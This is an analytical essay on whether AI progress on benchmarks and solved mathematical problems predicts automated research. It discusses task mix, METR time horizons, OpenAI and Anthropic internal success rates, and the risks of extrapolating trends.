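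Familiar material can inflate scores, as the duplicates in Olmo 3's training data showed. Benchmark tasks are also tidier than real work. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Most real work depends on earlier conversations or on knowing an existing project. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic checks.

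In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met Epoch AI's standard for its employees, although two of the six lead its index of benchmark results. So benchmark scores can overstate usefulness even when contamination isn't the problem.

The claim about what research requires is weaker, because much research consists of search, recombination and engineering. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, describes BACON, an early program that looked for scientific laws by trying out ratios and products of measured quantities until one stayed constant. The planets show how such a search can work. Let D be a planet's distance from the Sun, relative to Earth's, and P the length of its year in Earth years:

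| | Earth | Mars | Jupiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1 | 1.524 | 5.20 |
| P | 1 | 1.881 | 11.86 |
| D/P | 1 | 0.810 | 0.438 |
| D²/P | 1 | 1.235 | 2.280 |
| D³/P² | 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Let D be a planet's distance from the Sun and P the length of its year. D/P falls and D²/P rises with each planet farther from the Sun, so the obvious next step is to multiply them. The product, D³/P², is constant, which is Kepler's third law. A program can find the law this way without a concept of gravity, but someone still has to choose distance and year length as the quantities to compare.

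King's example of recombination is Don Swanson's work in the 1980s, which connected separate medical literatures on fish oil, blood thickness, and Raynaud's syndrome, a circulatory disorder. No publication had linked fish oil directly to the syndrome, so Swanson's hypothesis was new even though its parts had already been published.

Engineering takes up much of modern AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) divides this research into deciding what to do, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January, OpenAI's researchers used coding agents mainly to write research and infrastructure code. By August, they also used them heavily for technical help and for monitoring runs. High-level planning remained a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

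However, a small part of research that resists automation can limit how much AI speeds up the whole. If routine work takes 70% of the time on a project and AI does it instantly, the project still takes 30% as long as before, so automating routine work can make it at most about 3.3 times faster. OpenAI likewise expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks. The cautious argument therefore requires only that some unavoidable step go beyond familiar material.

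AI models fail less on unfamiliar material than they used to. Newer models do far better than older ones on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 and the altered laws of SciLaws-Bench. Learned weather models make errors on record heat, but these are less relevant here because the models are specialised networks and researchers still dispute what causes the errors.

Models still fail more often on unfamiliar work, so the argument gives a good reason to expect a delay. But forecasters cannot use it to calculate how long the delay will be.

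### Why solved open problems might mean the opposite

The optimistic argument also has three premises:

1. AI has settled open problems whose answers nobody could look up.
2. It must therefore be able to reason beyond its training data.
3. An ability to do that in mathematics will carry over to research in general.
4. Wider automated research will therefore follow soon.

The first premise is true, and three results from late 2026 are far more impressive than the literature searches that people mistook for discoveries a year earlier.

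The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. For a list of n numbers, the standard method takes roughly n² steps, and theorists had assumed that no method could lower the exponent. They made a similar assumption, with an exponent of 3, about finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. In October 2026 Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published a proof that refutes both assumptions, with exponents of 1.9992 and 2.9995. They had simplified and strengthened a proof produced by an internal model at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. For a million numbers, the lower exponent alone would save only about 1% of the steps. The result's importance is theoretical, because computer scientists had relied on these assumptions to argue that many other problems can't be solved much faster.

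A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with AI, appeared in November. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. In December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. GeekRadar reports that the model constructed "exotic" spheres, which can be matched to the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly, and that the proof-checking language Lean confirms the main result.

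These results rule out retrieval of the answer, but they leave open how much came from known techniques. The disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, for example, relied on existing tools, as does much human mathematics. When Grigori Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, he built on Ricci flow, a technique that Richard Hamilton had introduced two decades earlier. Perelman added important ideas of his own, and using a known technique did not make his proof retrieval.

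A computer-checked proof is a derivation in the strictest sense, since every step follows from stated axioms, but the proof doesn't show whether the model found it by understanding the problem or by trying many familiar moves.

So the second premise is true if "beyond its training data" means reaching conclusions that are not in the data, but less secure if it means inventing concepts. King regards inventing concepts as an unresolved challenge for discovery programs, and researchers still disagree about whether language models can make conceptual leaps like Einstein's. The difference may matter less for forecasts than it seems, because a system that could settle the Riemann hypothesis by recombining existing ideas could also take over much ordinary research.

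The weakest premise is that success will carry over from mathematics to other fields. Mathematical answers can be checked exactly, so developers can automatically reward a model for correct answers during training. After training, the model can make many attempts and keep only those that pass the check.

Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 proposed solutions are right. An exact checker finds those 10 and rejects the rest. If a field has only expert reviewers, who accept 90% of right solutions and 10% of wrong ones, they will accept 9 right solutions and 99 wrong ones. Only about 8% of the accepted solutions will be right, and someone will have to test all 108 in the laboratory to find them.

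Mistakes are also found sooner in mathematics. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model. It withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Researchers who chose the wrong drug target might not find out until a clinical trial failed years later.

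Success so far has been uneven. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on Epoch AI's math index but 164 on the software index, where Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 167. That gap is small, and software is also fairly easy to check. Epoch AI also found that progress sped up when reasoning models arrived in 2024, but warns that it may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

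Tasks that require judgment are a better test of transfer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's measurements with more open-ended work. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, answers "no", based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval.

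Forecasters also need to know how many problems the models tried and failed to solve. A single success shows that a model can solve a problem of that kind, but a forecast of automated research depends on how often models succeed. OpenAI described its earlier collection of scientific results from GPT-5 as curated illustrations, not a systematic sample, so forecasters can't use it to estimate a success rate.

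### How the mix of tasks changes the score

Both arguments treat a model's success rate as if it belonged to the model alone, but it also depends on the tasks. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model succeeds on 95% of familiar tasks and 40% of unfamiliar ones. If p is the share of familiar tasks, its overall success rate is

S = 0.95p + 0.40(1 − p)

| | Share of familiar tasks | Overall success |
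|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 80% | 84% |
| Research work | 30% | 56.5% |

The model is the same in both rows. A forecaster who used the 84% to predict the result on the research work would be off by 27.5 percentage points, even if nobody had cheated and the benchmark had no contaminated questions.

A forecaster can't work out a model's success rate at research from its benchmark score alone. Suppose 80% of the benchmark tasks are familiar to the model, but only 30% of the research tasks are. A model that solved every familiar task and 20% of the unfamiliar ones would score 84% on the benchmark but succeed at only 44% of the research tasks. A model that solved 84% of both kinds would succeed at 84% of the tasks in both the benchmark and the research work. To predict success at research, a forecaster needs separate success rates for familiar and unfamiliar tasks, as well as the share of each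 in the research work.

The same arithmetic can hide progress from people watching the benchmark. If a new version raises success on unfamiliar tasks from 40% to 60%, the benchmark score rises by only four points, to 88%, while success at the research work rises by 14 points, to 70.5%.

Long projects magnify the difference. If a project requires ten tasks to succeed, and failures are independent, a model with an 84% success rate on each task completes 17% of projects, while one with a 56.5% rate completes 0.3%. These figures are too pessimistic because real agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes, but they show why a model with a moderate success rate on single tasks may complete almost no projects on its own.

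### Success rates inside AI companies

One way around the problem is to measure success on the work itself. In November 2026 OpenAI published estimates of how often its coding agents complete tasks from its own researchers without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

| Kind of task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
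|---|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs | not given | 79% |
| Writing code that runs models for users | not given | 25% |

The gap between the last two rows doesn't match the usual view that AI agents are best at programming. Code for running models may have to fit large internal systems that no public text describes, whereas problems in training runs may be similar to one another. Whatever the reason, an average over all research tasks would be a poor guide to any one of them.

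The rise since March is probably real, but some of it may come from the choice of tasks. As The Rundown AI notes, the task mix changed, so researchers may have become better at choosing what to delegate. If they delegated only monitoring and code that runs models, and the success rate for each stayed at its reported level, average success would rise from 36 to 52% as monitoring grew from 20 to 50% of the tasks.

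The figures also cover only work that researchers chose to hand over. In its September report, OpenAI says people intervened at least once in over half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks from the previous six months. It estimated success with an AI classifier and left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain.

The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's researchers still criticise the agents' judgment. In interviews they credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. This evidence is weak because it depends on recollection, but it counts against the view that agents can only carry out people's ideas.

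Anthropic instead measures how much of its AI research and development Claude leads, and estimates that this share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The measure weights tasks by human working time, and Claude provides some of the ratings.

Neither company's figure shows how much faster research as a whole is going. METR tried to measure this at Anthropic and found that the company's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It judged that AI assistance probably explains most of the acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

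However, METR had no control group, so it could not measure how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI help. Outsiders can't fully check METR's reasoning either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

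### Time horizons

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, rates an AI agent by the length of the tasks it can complete. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it, which METR measures or estimates. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the agent's success rate across tasks of different lengths, and the 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The time horizon measures how difficult a task the agent can do, not how long the agent works.

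According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about one working week, and the horizon of the leading models doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A model succeeds at about half of the tasks as long as its horizon, but its chance of success can differ greatly from task to task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, always succeeded at around a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts would therefore not have helped with many of its failures.

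OpenAI's figures allow a rough comparison with real work. A curve like METR's, fitted to the October success rates for the two task lengths, crosses 50% at a little over two hours. Astra's horizon on METR's tasks is about 40 hours, roughly 17 times longer. The rates of improvement are closer. Between March and October, OpenAI's figures improved by the equivalent of 1.5 to 2.8 doublings in task length, or one doubling every 2.5 to 4.6 months.

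If both horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, OpenAI's agents would take about 15 months to match, on real work, Astra's current horizon on METR's tasks. This is a very uncertain estimate of the delay in the cautious argument. METR's human testers lack an experienced employee's background knowledge, so they take longer, which makes the horizon look longer. Changes in OpenAI's mix of tasks could also have affected both the level and the trend of its agents' horizon.

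The trend depends on the choice of tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 when METR enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks, although the models had not changed. The estimated horizon fell 57% for one version of GPT-4 and rose 55% for GPT-5. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, and had estimated the times for the rest.

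The results also became more sensitive to the method of analysis as models began to solve nearly all the tasks. METR (2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%. By May 2026 METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the November update added much longer tasks.

### Extending the curve

Extending any of these trends is extrapolation, with the same problem as the kinetic-energy measurements on slow objects: several rules fit the known data and then diverge. Starting from a horizon of 40 hours, three rules give very different forecasts:

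| Rule | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 3.6 months | 400 hours | 4,100 hours |
| Doubles every 7 months, the average from 2019 to 2025 | 130 hours | 430 hours |
| Starts with 3.6-month doublings but levels off at 400 hours | 210 hours | 370 hours |

After two years, the forecasts range from about nine working weeks to two working years. The third rule would be hard to detect today. At 40 hours, its curve has reached only a tenth of its ceiling, and its doubling time has lengthened from 3.6 months to about four. METR's measurements are far too noisy to show that difference.

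METR defends its exponential trend by noting that it fits the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, and that growth has shown no sign of slowing. Fitting a curve that levels off would also be unreliable, because small changes in the early data can greatly change the estimated ceiling. These are good reasons to describe past growth as exponential but weaker reasons to expect it to continue, because a ceiling may exist even if it is hard to estimate.

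Recent forecasts have mostly been too low. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, extrapolated the past trend with some acceleration and predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026), she considered this much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours (confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours). Astra's 40 hours would be at the top of her range, although METR has since changed its tasks.

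A forecast based on mechanism did no better in its first year. *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, put growth at about tenfold a year and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by reward) took up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. Tenfold a year is a doubling every 3.6 months, and METR still found that rate in November. The slowdown could still come in 2027.

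Forecasts based on Anthropic's figures for Claude depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. If the share was 1% in February and 26% in August, continued exponential growth would have taken it past 100% in November, which is impossible. An S-shaped curve through the same two points reaches 90% in early 2027, and a straight line does so around the end of that year. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and nearly fully automates it by the end of the year. That is a reasonable reading of the trend, but the two figures alone could support a date almost a year earlier or later.

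### When the mechanism matters

If future tasks resemble those already measured, a forecaster can rely on a model's measured success on real work without knowing whether it reasons from first principles. For instance, a manager deciding whether agents should monitor next month's training runs needs to know their recent success rate, how much harm a missed fault would do, and whether the new runs are likely to resemble past ones. The manager doesn't need to know whether the agents understand the faults or just recognise them. The US National Hurricane Center can judge DeepMind's storm forecasts in the same way, as long as next season's storms resemble those of recent years.

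How agents succeed matters more when a forecast covers kinds of work on which they haven't been measured. OpenAI says that it has built an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, and aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A researcher also has to choose problems, and agents have done too little high-level planning for anyone to judge how well they would do it. Their planning may improve with the same progress if they succeed by using methods that work on many kinds of problem, but it could lag for years if they succeed because of practice on tasks that a computer can score.

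Forecasts of self-reinforcing acceleration depend on a feedback loop, which Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks into three links: better models supply more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He thinks METR's findings make full automation likely sooner but only moderately strengthen the case for an explosive feedback loop. A twofold speed-up shows that a shortage of computing power has not yet stopped extra labour from helping. It still could, because agents that propose ten times as many experiments need more computing power to run them, and trends in the agents' success rates would not reveal that limit in advance.

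Forecasters can address the gap between measured and future work without looking inside a model. A company could draw tasks at random from everything its researchers do, including the tasks they normally keep for themselves, and give them to agents. It could publish the success rate for each kind of task and the share of working time each takes, keeping the mix of tasks the same from quarter to quarter. A rise in the success rates could not then come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate. The rates for choosing problems would show whether agents were improving at the part of research where their record is now thinnest.
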